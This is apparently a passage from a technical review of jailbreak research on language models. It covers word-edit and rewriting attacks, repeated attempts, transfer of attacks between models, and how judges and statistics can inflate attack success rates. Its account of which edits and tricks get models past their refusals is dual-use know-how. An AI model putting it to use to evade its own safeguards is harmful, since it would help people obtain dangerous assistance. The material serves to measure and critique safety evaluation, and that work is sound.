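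They also suspect that developers' own safety training and tests depend on the same cues, because the method worked on every model they tried. That could be right, but Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalization would predict much the same result if the rewritten requests were unlike anything in the safety training, whatever cues it contained.

### Why is the effect so much larger than that of one word?

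The main reason is probably how much of the request is edited. A request may contain several signs of harm, and replacing one leaves others that can still cause a refusal.

Small effects can also add up quickly. Suppose one edit lowers a model's refusal rate from 90% to 80%, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues measured. The odds of an answer rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If every further edit multiplied the odds by the same factor, a model that began by answering 3.86% of requests would have these odds of answering after k edits:

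$$\text{odds}_k = 2.25^{k} \times \frac{0.0386}{1 - 0.0386}$$

Six edits would raise the share of answers to about 84%, and seven would raise it to about 92%. A modest effect from one word is therefore compatible with a very large effect from a full rewrite. These figures are only illustrative, since neither study measured how edits combine. They are probably also too high, because most of the refusals that disappeared after a one-word edit did not become harmful answers.

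The choice of models explains less of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters, while Golchin and Wetter included much larger commercial ones. But Golchin and Wetter's smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, was one of the easiest to jailbreak, so size can't be the main reason.

The prompts also differed. Zhang and colleagues mostly used OR-Bench requests and had to leave out those whose alarming word had no neutral synonym, though a full rewrite can include them. If alarming words matter more in those requests, leaving them out would make the one-word effect look smaller.

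Many of the changes that Zhang and colleagues reported were drops in refusal, which are easier to achieve than unsafe, practical answers, so this difference in outcomes should have narrowed the gap between the two studies. The gap is wider when only harmful answers are compared, at 4 points or less in Zhang and colleagues' study and 69 or more in the other. However, the two judges may have used different standards. A judge has to decide whether advice about an invented world would work in the real one, and a stricter judge might reject many of the answers that GPT-5.1 accepted.

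### When the model doesn't refuse but doesn't help

The choice of judge can change a result by more than most edits do. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They scored the responses with three judges: a search for stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring criteria. The table gives the averages for the three target models.

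| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Original requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks by one measure and worst by another. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers, and 31 only translated the request back into English, which made them useless even though they contained no refusal. The success rate of rewriting, the attack closest to a word edit, fell from 88.0% to 22.7% when the judge required a specific and convincing answer.

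Llama 2 and Vicuna are from 2023, so the rates are mostly of historical interest. The disagreement between judges matters more, but it doesn't show which judge was right, because Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels. When an attack produced several answers, the judges also didn't always score the same one. The classifier gave translation a much higher score than the Qwen3 judge did and nested fiction a much lower one, so it wasn't simply stricter than the other judges.

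Souly and colleagues compared automatic ratings with human ones. Five labellers rated 1,361 answers from four models of the time, and the researchers put both sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking for refusal phrases, one of the automatic methods, overrated the answers by an average of 0.48. It also tended to reverse the human ranking of the attacks (correlation −0.39).

Their own grader, StrongREJECT, overrated answers by only 0.01. It combines a refusal check with ratings of how specific and convincing the answer is, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

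$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. For example, if someone asks for a soup recipe, the answer "soup is a warm and wonderful food" is not a refusal, but it should score close to 0.

Golchin and Wetter used StrongREJECT's requests but not its grader, so their 88.06% is not a StrongREJECT score. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B against 37 attacks from earlier research, and most of the attacks scored far lower than earlier papers had claimed. The best attack on each model averaged 0.74.

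### Answers that lose quality

An attack can also make a model less capable. To measure this separately from willingness to answer, Souly and colleagues tested the same 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without an attack, so an attack can only change the quality of its answers. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions.

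Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about maths or biology, used attacks to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were correct. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the attack}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

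Accuracy after an attack covers only the questions the model answered, so an attack that rarely succeeds can still have a low tax. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. After an attack called PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, the tax was as high as 91%, which would leave only about 8% of its answers correct. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate did not predict its tax.

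One of their tests did roughly the opposite of a jailbreak word edit, making harmless prompts look harmful. They had GPT-4o put alarming words into maths problems, so that a sum about apples might become a sum about bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku then refused 92.8% of them. The sums were still harmless, so the wording clearly mattered. But the researchers reworded each problem up to five times until the model refused it, so the percentage partly reflects the repeated attempts. When attacks got past these refusals, Claude's accuracy fell by up to 26%.

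As a check, they replaced the alarming words with harmless but odd ones, such as unicorns and magic potions. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original problems but only 52.0% of the rewritten ones. The two sets may not match problem for problem, so the comparison is rough. The rewriting may have damaged some of the problems, or the strange settings may have confused the model. Either would be a concern for intent laundering, which also moves requests to invented settings, and is a reason to check whether the answers are correct as well as whether they look practical.

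The loss may be smaller in newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues, found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting. The earlier study found no such improvement between Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Swapping in a synonym might cause very little loss because it leaves most of the request intact, but neither study tested single-word edits.

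### How far to trust the judges

A better scoring rule reduces judging errors but doesn't remove them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six ways of judging jailbreaks and reports that they differ widely in how well they agree with human judgments, even when they use the same model as the judge. The two strongest methods split the judgment into smaller steps. StrongREJECT checks for refusal before rating quality, and JADES breaks the harmful request into separate criteria.

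A judge that works on one kind of answer may also fail on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on answers from unfamiliar attacks and models, and on different types of harm, and finds no consistent link between individual judges' scores and human ratings. Word edits create this problem because they can change the style of the answer as well as the request. A judge developed mostly on plain instructions may do badly when the same instructions appear in a story.

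This is one reason to treat the 90% agreement between GPT-5.1 and the experts as specific to those answers, not as a fixed property of GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also rewrote the requests, so if it changed a request's meaning, it may have missed the change when judging for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate judge for the final score.

### What happens over repeated attempts?

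A higher ASR can also come from trying more often. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If a model complies with a harmful request on 10% of independent attempts, counting the request as a success when any of ten attempts works raises the reported rate from 10% to about 65%, even though the chance of compliance on each attempt stays the same.

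In practice, some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own chance of success, θᵢ. For K requests and N attempts at each, the expected ASR is:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ 1 - (1 - \theta_i)^N \right]$$

The same average for a single attempt can lead to very different results over ten.

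| Chance of success per attempt | Average for one attempt | Expected ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 10% | 65% |
| 20% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% | 45% |
| 100% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% |

So if attempts succeed 10% of the time on average, ten independent attempts per request can be expected to succeed at least once on at most 65% of requests. To predict the actual figure, a researcher also needs to know how the success rate varies between requests.

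The laundering results show this variation. Golchin and Wetter let GPT-5.1 try again on the requests that had failed, and by the last round the mean ASR had reached 96.47% on AdvBench, 91.60% on HarmBench and 97.95% on StrongREJECT. On HarmBench, the first rewrite succeeded on 79.10% of requests. If the second attempt had been as likely to succeed, the ASR would have risen to about 96%. It rose to 84.65%, so the second attempt worked on only about 27% of the remaining requests. The failures were concentrated in requests that were hard to rewrite or that the models recognized anyway.

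Repetition can't explain most of the effect, though. The original HarmBench requests had a mean ASR of 10.55% on a single attempt. Five independent attempts at that average rate would be expected to reach 43% at most, well below 91.60%. But the 43% is calculated, and a fair comparison would have given the original requests five attempts too.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Llama 2 7B. When they tried each of the 50 original requests once, none succeeded according to any of the three judges. When they tried each request 100 times without changing the wording, every request produced at least one answer without a refusal phrase. The trained classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes and the Qwen3 judge counted 50%, while one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. If someone had reworded each request 100 times and got the same results, the rewording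 would have looked very effective.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of harmless answers as successes, a model that never gives harmful help will appear to have an ASR of about 40% after ten independent attempts.

A one-attempt rate and a ten-attempt rate measure different things, even if both papers call them the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. Each number may be accurate, but comparing them is meaningless.

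### Reporting the best of several variants

Researchers who try several edits often report the most successful one. This can inflate the result even if they send each edited prompt only once.

Researchers might choose the best variant separately for each request, which amounts to repeated attempts. When Souly and colleagues did this with their 37 attacks, the average score rose from 0.74 for the best single attack on each model to between 0.95 and 0.99. The higher scores are a reasonable estimate of what someone could achieve by trying all 37 attacks and recognizing the best answer, but they don't measure how well any single attack works.

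Researchers might instead choose the edit with the highest overall ASR and report that number. Some of its lead will be due to luck. Suppose ten equally good edits each have a 10% chance of success on each of 50 requests. The highest measured ASR among the ten will average about 17%. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the edit on one set of requests and measuring its ASR on another.

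Changing how many variants an attack can try may reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues first allowed the rewriting attack up to 25 answers from Vicuna and the fiction attack only one, and rewriting won by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack up to five, fiction won by 66% to 16%. They had also changed how the rewriting attack searched, which may have contributed to the reversal.

### Newer models

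The models in the laundering study have newer successors. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested four of the flagship models available at the time with 1,000 jailbreaks that a program had put together at random and 500 assembled with expert guidance. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of these jailbreaks were "universal", meaning that they worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

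| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A result of 0 successful jailbreaks out of 1,000 is good but doesn't prove that a model is secure. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and there were over 100 million possible combinations. Many word-level searches also adapt to the target model's answers, and Timm and colleagues left out attacks of this kind.

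These zeros can't be fairly compared with the 70% to 80% that older Claude models scored after a single rewrite, so they don't show that the problem is solved in newer models. FAR.AI tested only requests about weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have put the most work into safeguards, while AdvBench and HarmBench include many less extreme requests. FAR.AI also counted jailbreaks that can combine several techniques, so its counts don't show how often changing words alone would get a harmful answer from any of the four models.

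## Do edits found on one model work on another?

Some edits do, but how many depends on the two models, how researchers found the edits and what they count as success. Few studies have directly tested whether word edits transfer between chat models. The most detailed, from 2025, reported success rates close to 100% on several models, but much of that success may come from repeated attempts and other text in the prompts.

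### Transfer rate and gain

Suppose an over-cautious source model refuses a set of harmless questions, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" A program edits the questions, for instance by changing "kill" to "stop", and the source model then answers 60 of them. Researchers send the same 60 edited questions to a target model, which answers 30. The transfer rate is the share of successes on the source that are also successes on the target:

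$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{n_{\text{edited}}}{n_{\text{source}}} = \frac{30}{60} = 50\%$$

This doesn't mean that the edits changed the target's behaviour in half the cases, because the target may be less cautious than the source. If it had already answered 12 of those 30 questions in their original wording, the edits made a difference to only 18. The gain over the unedited prompt subtracts the answers that the target would have given anyway:

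$$\text{gain} = \frac{n_{\text{edited}} - n_{\text{original}}}{n_{\text{source}}} = \frac{30 - 12}{60} = 30 \text{ percentage points}$$

Here n_source is the number of edits that worked on the source, n_edited is the number of those that also worked on the target, and n_original is the number of those 60 questions that the target answers unedited. The calculation assumes that the target refused the other 30 originals. If it had answered 6 of them, the edits would have turned those 6 answers into refusals, and the gain would be (30 − 18)/60, or 20 points. Researchers therefore need to send the target all 60 original questions, not just the 30 whose edited versions worked on it.

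Meade and colleagues did a similar subtraction for universal triggers, but averaged over all requests in a test rather than only those where the trigger had worked on the source model.

Luck can make the transfer rate misleadingly low. Suppose every edit has a 20% chance of success per attempt on either model, and the program retries each question until it records a success on the source model. If each successful edit is then tried once on the target model, the transfer rate will be about 20%, even though the edits work equally well on both models. Rerunning the successful edits on the source would show this, because only about 20% would succeed there too.

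Answers to the same jailbreak prompt vary a lot. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 1. For nearly one in five prompts, the scores included both 0 and 1. A test that samples one answer from each model could easily misclassify such a prompt as effective or ineffective.

### Why might an attack work on only one model?

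Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, proposed that long additions to a prompt fail on new models because the search fits them too closely to the source model. They designed a word-editing method, Perceived-importance Flatten (PiF), to avoid this.

Their explanation relies on a measure they call perceived importance. They gave a model a request followed by an unfinished sentence about the request's intent, then removed each word of the request in turn and measured how much the model's prediction for the end of the sentence changed. TextFooler's leave-one-out ranking is similar, but it measures each word's effect on a label rather than on the predicted intent.

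Their main example is a five-word request for help making a weapon, in which two of the words name the harm. The source model is Llama 2 7B Chat and the target is the 13B version. The researchers measured importance with and without a 19-token suffix, which they had found on the source model using the search method of Zou and colleagues. The table shows sums of their figures.

| Model and prompt | Two words that name the harm | Three other words | Suffix |
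|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before chat and safety training, original request | 41% | 59% | |
| Source, original request | 58% | 42% | |
| Target, original request | 58% | 42% | |
| Source, with suffix | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Target, with suffix | 26% | 39% | 35% |

Before safety training, all five words mattered about equally, but afterwards the words that named the harm mattered more. The suffix accounted for most of the importance on the source model, but much less on the target. The same thing happened with PAIR, an attack that uses another model to rewrite the prompt. The 130 tokens it added around the request accounted for 67% of the importance on the source and 43% on the target.

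Lin and colleagues conclude that these additions work by shifting the source model's focus away from the harmful words, and that the target model can focus on those words again. Their table only partly supports this. With the suffix in place, the two harmful words and the three other words both averaged 13% importance per word on the target. The harmful words had no extra importance, yet suffixes of this kind succeeded on only 1.4% of AdvBench requests on that model. If an even spread of importance were enough to hide a request's intent, this suffix should have worked. This is a single example, but it is the one they use to explain the theory.

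They also swapped the two halves of each addition to see whether its effect depended on word order. On the source model, the suffix's importance dropped from 63% to 40%, and the PAIR text's from 67% to 49%. The additions evidently depend on the exact order of their tokens. That fits the idea of overfitting, though a sensible paragraph would also lose some of its effect with its halves swapped.

To compare the attacks across all of AdvBench, Lin and colleagues added up the change in every token's importance between the source and target models. The total was about 12,900 for the suffixes, 9,300 for PAIR and 1,900 for PiF. PiF had some advantage because it adds little or no text, which leaves fewer tokens to count. But length can't be the whole explanation, since PAIR's prompts were much longer than the suffixes and still had a lower total.

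Probe results from Klerings and colleagues suggest that a model may recognize a harmful request and answer it anyway. If that is typical, a jailbreak doesn't need to change what the model predicts about intent, and PiF may work for another reason.

### How does Perceived-importance Flatten differ?

Unlike most of the word edits in earlier sections, PiF mostly changes words other than those that name the harm. It selects words with little importance and replaces them with words that fit the same place in the sentence, giving priority to replacements that change the source model's prediction about intent. It rejects edits that lower a sentence similarity score too much. These edits are meant to spread importance evenly over the request instead of concentrating it in one long addition.

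Lin and colleagues describe the replacements as synonyms, but their illustration lists "the", "we" and "and" as candidates to replace "to". A language model assigns these words high probability in that position, and BERT-ATTACK also used such words. In a request for a soup recipe, replacing "to" with "and" might leave the request understandable but ungrammatical.

PiF usually chooses edits with BERT-Large, a larger version of the model that researchers were attacking in 2019, and then tries them on the target model. BERT fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation, so it neither refuses nor answers a harmful request. No edit can therefore succeed on the source model, which makes it impossible to calculate a transfer rate for the main results.

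The choice of source model made little difference. With Llama 2 13B Chat as the target, PiF succeeded on 100% of AdvBench requests using BERT-Large, 99.8% using a smaller BERT and 97.7% using Llama 2 7B Chat. This could mean that the edits affect something many models share, as Lin and colleagues hope. It could also mean that the source model contributes little, and that almost any small edit would have worked under the same conditions. A run with random replacements would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparisons don't include one.

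### What does the 97.7% on GPT-4 mean?

In the paper's tests, PiF succeeded on 97.7% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4. A response only had to avoid a list of stock refusal phrases to count as a success. The table shows this rate for eight models, along with GPT-3.5's average rating of how harmful the responses were. None of these tests included a separate filter.

| Target model | Year | No refusal phrase | Average harmfulness (1 to 5) |
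|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 2023 | 100.0% | 3.87 |
| Vicuna 13B | 2023 | 99.8% | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 100.0% | 4.01 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 97.7% | 2.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 100.0% | 4.30 |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 93.1% | 2.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 79.4% | 1.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2024 | 80.4% | 2.45 |

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. How the models compare also depends heavily on the choice of measure. The five open and closed models with success rates above 97% look almost identical in the third column, but GPT-4's responses were much less harmful than those of the other four.

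On the harmfulness scale, a 1 is a refusal or a change of subject. A 2 is a warning or some general, theoretical information, and a 3 is related content that isn't plainly harmful and doesn't fully serve the user's purpose. GPT-4's average of 2.53 falls between those last two. Claude's average is lower still. If it covers all the responses and every refusal scored 1, the responses without a refusal phrase averaged about 1.93:

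$$\frac{1.74 - 0.206 \times 1}{0.794} \approx 1.93$$

So a success rate of almost 80% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is compatible with answers that gave, on average, no more than general information. A few responses may have been very harmful, but the average doesn't support the claim that Claude helped with four out of five requests.

Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-4 under a stricter rule, which counted an edit as successful only if another GPT-4 call found harmful content in the response. The success rate fell to 63.6%. Even this number is difficult to interpret, because the search used the same judge to decide when an edit had succeeded. The judge also received only the response, so it could detect potentially harmful content but not whether the response answered the original request.

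The stricter rule also narrowed PiF's lead over its competitors. On GPT-4, PiF beat an earlier attack called ReNeLLM by 97.7% to 71.6% when success was scored by refusal phrases, but by only 63.6% to 58.9% when GPT-4 was the judge. The competitors' figures came from their own papers, so differences in the tests could account for the smaller gap.

In their main comparison with suffixes, Lin and colleagues used a weak version of the suffix attack, searching for each suffix on a single source model. When they used the settings that the attack's designers recommended, its success rate rose from 1.4% to 32.1% on Llama 2 and from 27.2% to 46.9% on GPT-4. PiF still did far better on the same measure, but the size of the increase on Llama 2 suggests that some of the poor transfer in the original comparison came from how the researchers ran the search, not from a general weakness of long additions.

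### How much of the success came from the edits?

PiF could try several edits on the target model before one succeeded. It searched for up to 20 rounds with most models and up to 50 with the GPT models, though it needed an average of only 2.9 queries to Llama 2 13B Chat. Because the search used feedback from the target, the headline results don't measure whether an edit found entirely on one model works on another.

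In a better test, reported in an appendix, PiF made all its edits using the source model and then had one attempt on the target. The success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat fell from 100% to 72.7%, which is still high for a single attempt, and average harmfulness fell from 3.87 to 3.05. The appendix gives no one-query result for GPT-4 or any other target, so the drop there could be larger or smaller.

The results also lack a comparison with the unedited requests, so the gain over them is unknown. The nearest substitute is the test by Nguyen and colleagues, in which single attempts at unedited requests never succeeded on Llama 2 7B. If the 13B model was similarly resistant, most of the 72.7% was probably a gain over the unedited requests.

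That gain may not come from the word edits, though. In the examples that Lin and colleagues print, fixed text around the edited request makes it look as if the assistant has already agreed to help. In one example, the only edit to the request itself replaced "information" with "data". Such a minor change seems unlikely to turn a refusal into an answer by itself. StrongREJECT includes a similar trick as a separate jailbreak, so the added text may well have had its own effect.

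To find out what the edits contributed, researchers would need to compare four versions of each request:

| Request | Without the fixed text | With the fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | Does the target answer anyway? | Effect of the fixed text |
| Edited words | Effect of the edits | Combined effect |

If each version gets the same number of attempts, subtracting the top row from the bottom row would give the gain from the edits. The 97.7% belongs in the bottom right cell, if the printed examples are typical. Without figures for the other three cells, it is weak evidence that word edits transfer to GPT-4, though it shows that the attack as a whole often got past GPT-4's refusals in 2023 and 2024.

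### Strength and similarity

Angell and colleagues asked more broadly when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from StrongREJECT, which applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, producing about two million answers in all.

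Most of these strategies use role play, persuasion, encodings or extra instructions, so the results apply to word edits only indirectly. But the measurements avoid several of PiF's problems. The prompts were the same for every model, and nobody adjusted them in response to a target's answers. The judge followed StrongREJECT's criteria and compared each answer with the original request.

For each edited prompt p̃ based on an original request p, the researchers calculated a jailbreak's strength, μ, and its success, δ:

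$$\mu(\tilde{p}) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{judge}(p, r_j) \qquad \delta(\tilde{p}) = \max_{j}\, \mathrm{judge}(p, r_j)$$

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the model's ten answers, which the judge scores from 0 to 1. Strength is the average score and success is the highest. If one answer scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the jailbreak has a strength of only 0.09 but a success of 0.9. Strength therefore separates prompts that work reliably from prompts that worked once by chance, whereas a simple transfer rate counts them equally.

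The other measurement is how similar two models are inside. The researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations for the last token of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt, they then found the 100 others with the closest activations. Two models are similar if they produce the same neighbours:

$$m(f, f') = \frac{|G_f \cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f \cup G_{f'}|}$$

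G_f is the list of links from each prompt to its neighbours in model f, and G_f′ is the corresponding list for the other model, f′. The formula divides the number of links that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one.

For example, suppose four prompts ask for a tomato soup recipe, a lentil soup recipe, a poem about rain and a song about snow, and each prompt has one link, to its nearest neighbour. In one model, the two recipes are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the poem and the song. The other model has the same links, except that the poem's nearest neighbour is the lentil soup recipe. Three of the five distinct links appear in both models, so the models' similarity is 3/5 = 0.6.

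This measure works for models with different vocabularies and numbers of layers because it compares neighbours, not the activations themselves. Using harmless prompts also prevents two models from scoring high just because they refuse the same requests. Most pairs of models scored below 0.5, the score at which two models share about two-thirds of their neighbours.

### How well does similarity predict transfer?

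For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak's strength on one (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success was stronger on the source than every failure.

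Jailbreak strength predicted transfer better when the models were more similar. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, while AUROCs for less similar pairs varied widely, and some were high. Strong jailbreaks therefore seem likely to transfer between similar models, but they may also transfer between less similar ones.

In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and said that models from the same family tended to be more similar. Models in a family often share training data, and developers sometimes train the smaller ones on the larger ones' outputs. Shared safety data could make two models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, and their similar activations would then be just another result of their common origin.

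The correlation was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 pairs, and in three of the pairs both models are Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The tighter correlation could reflect model size, as Angell and colleagues suggest, or it could depend on which six models they tested.

AUROC can also be high when few jailbreaks transfer. If only 2% of prompts succeed on the target, ranking prompts by their strength on the source can still put those few above the rest. Angell said in the talk that success rates were fairly low overall. An attacker could use the ranking to choose which prompts to try, but a safety tester who needs to know how often the target gives harmful help still has to measure that directly.

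To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers trained source models to imitate a target's answers to harmless prompts. This training increased both similarity and transfer in all three pairs they tried.

Edits found on one model may not work on another from the same family, as Meade and colleagues found with universal triggers for two sizes of Llama 2. Those triggers may have been weak on the source model, which would fit the results of Angell and colleagues, or they may have depended on details of one model, as Lin and colleagues argue. Neither newer study measured the similarity of the two Llama 2 models in this way, so neither can show which explanation is right.

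In PiF, BERT-Large was a slightly better source for attacking Llama 2 13B than another Llama 2 model was, even though BERT-Large has a different design and no safety training. This is consistent with the larger study, where attacks also transferred well between some less similar models. It suggests that similarity matters less when an attack gets several attempts and uses extra text that works on many models.

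### Ordinary language and encoded text

In the latest version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that jailbreaks giving the model a persona transferred far more often than those encoding the request. They suggest that models represent ordinary language in similar ways, so a persona affects many of them, while an encoded prompt exploits a quirk of one model.

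At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Most of the models Xie and colleagues tested couldn't handle encoded requests, so an encoded jailbreak could fail to transfer because the target model doesn't understand it, even if the target's refusals have the same weakness as the source model's.

Either explanation gives some reason to expect word edits to transfer, since the edited request remains in readable language. But readability alone doesn't make two models react to an edit in the same way. The edits that Jin and colleagues made were readable to all the old film-review classifiers, yet most still failed on a new classifier.

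*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) draws a related distinction between attacks on a model's input and attacks on its activations. It proves, for a simple case, that two networks can give identical outputs while representing their inputs differently, so a change to one network's activations has no matching effect in the other. In its experiments, attacks on the activations of language models jailbroke the model they were developed on but didn't transfer to others. Attacks on the input transferred between models that process both images and text, and attacks on activations could also transfer when the models' internal representations were aligned closely enough.

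Word edits change the input, so researchers can try them on any chat model. Steering along a refusal direction changes activations, and a direction from one model may mean nothing in another, which helps explain why researchers calculate a new direction for each model. But changing the input doesn't guarantee transfer. Suffixes also change the input, yet they transfer unreliably, and a search can find an edit that affects only the model it was run on.

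The first round of rewrites in Golchin and Wetter's study didn't depend on any source model, so it couldn't have this problem. Its success on all ten models is evidence that one method can work on many models, but not that edits fitted to one model will work on another.

### Do models react to the same words?

A word edit is more likely to transfer if the same words influence refusal in both models. The most direct evidence on this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tabulated how strongly each word pushes each model towards refusal. The correlations between a reference model's values and those of the other models ranged from 0.36 to 0.76.

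The reference scores account for about 58% of the variation in the other model's scores at the top of that range (0.76² ≈ 0.58), but only about 13% at the bottom. Using the reference table to choose which word to replace would therefore give fairly good choices for some models and often poor ones for others.

The models' rankings agreed more on the most extreme words. Sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models. If each table covers all 71,583 words, the top 1% contains about 716, so the shared words make up roughly 8% of it. Eight unrelated rankings would almost certainly have no word in common in their top 1%. Some agreement is unsurprising because five of the models are from the Qwen3.5 family, but the 60 words were also in the top 1% for the other three, which come from different developers.

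In the insertion test, adding alarming words to the end of a prompt made all eight models refuse more often. Zhang and colleagues took those words from a list of 99 based on the harm categories in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, rather than searching for weaknesses in one model.

These results mostly concern words that make refusal more likely, whereas a jailbreak has to make it less likely. Even if a word is at the top of both models' tables, replacing it could work on the source and fail on the target, because the rest of the prompt may contain other signs of harm that only the target reacts to.

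Changing the surrounding prompt can alter a word's influence at least as much as changing the model does. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between one model's word rankings on two sets of prompts, slightly lower than the weakest correlation between the reference model and another model.

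## Do word edits work across harm categories and tasks?

Researchers have used word edits on several kinds of task, but few studies have measured whether they work equally well across harm categories. Most report one success rate for a whole benchmark, so an edit that works fairly well on everything can get the same score as one that works very well on a few topics.

### What an average can hide

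Suppose a benchmark contains 400 requests about fraud and 100 about harassment, and an edit gets harmful answers to 90% of the fraud requests and 10% of the harassment requests.

| Category | Requests | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Harassment | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Whole benchmark | 500 | 370 | 74% |

The average of 74% mostly reflects the number of fraud requests. If the two categories swapped sizes, it would be 26%, and if they were equally large, it would be 50%. In general, for a benchmark with n requests, of which n_c belong to category c:

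$$\mathrm{ASR} = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{n}\, \mathrm{ASR}_c$$

Real benchmarks are often this uneven. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted 100 random AdvBench requests into categories. They found 27 about illegal activities, 18 about physical harm and 17 about malicious software, but only one about political campaigning and none about impersonation. When Xie and colleagues sorted ten earlier datasets for SORRY-Bench, they found about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud.

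Near-copies, like those in AdvBench, have a similar effect within a category, because one successful rewording can count many times.

The model's compliance rate before editing also matters. If it already answers 80% of the requests in a category, an edit can raise that rate by at most 20 percentage points, and most of the resulting ASR comes from requests the model would have answered anyway.

Tests of word edits also leave out prompts that have no neutral synonym to swap in, which can unbalance a benchmark. Suppose there are 100 requests in each of two categories, but a program can edit 90 in one and only 30 in the other. If the edits succeed 90% of the time in the first category and 10% in the second, the average over the edited prompts is 84/120, or 70%, instead of the 50% it would be if the two categories were weighted equally.

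### Jailbreaks in general

The most detailed results by harm category come from Chu and colleagues, who tried 17 jailbreaks on nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. They wrote or collected 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories based on the usage policies of five companies. Most of the jailbreaks were role-play templates, suffixes, encodings or automated rewrites, so the results describe jailbreaking in general rather than word edits.

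| Category | Original questions | With jailbreaks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 3% | 42% | +39 |
| Hate and harassment | 6% | 40% | +34 |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 37% | +29 |
| Disinformation | 8% | 49% | +41 |
| Privacy breaches | 8% | 43% | +35 |
| Physical harm | 10% | 42% | +32 |
| Malicious software | 15% | 47% | +32 |
| Bypassing safety filters | 26% | 56% | +30 |
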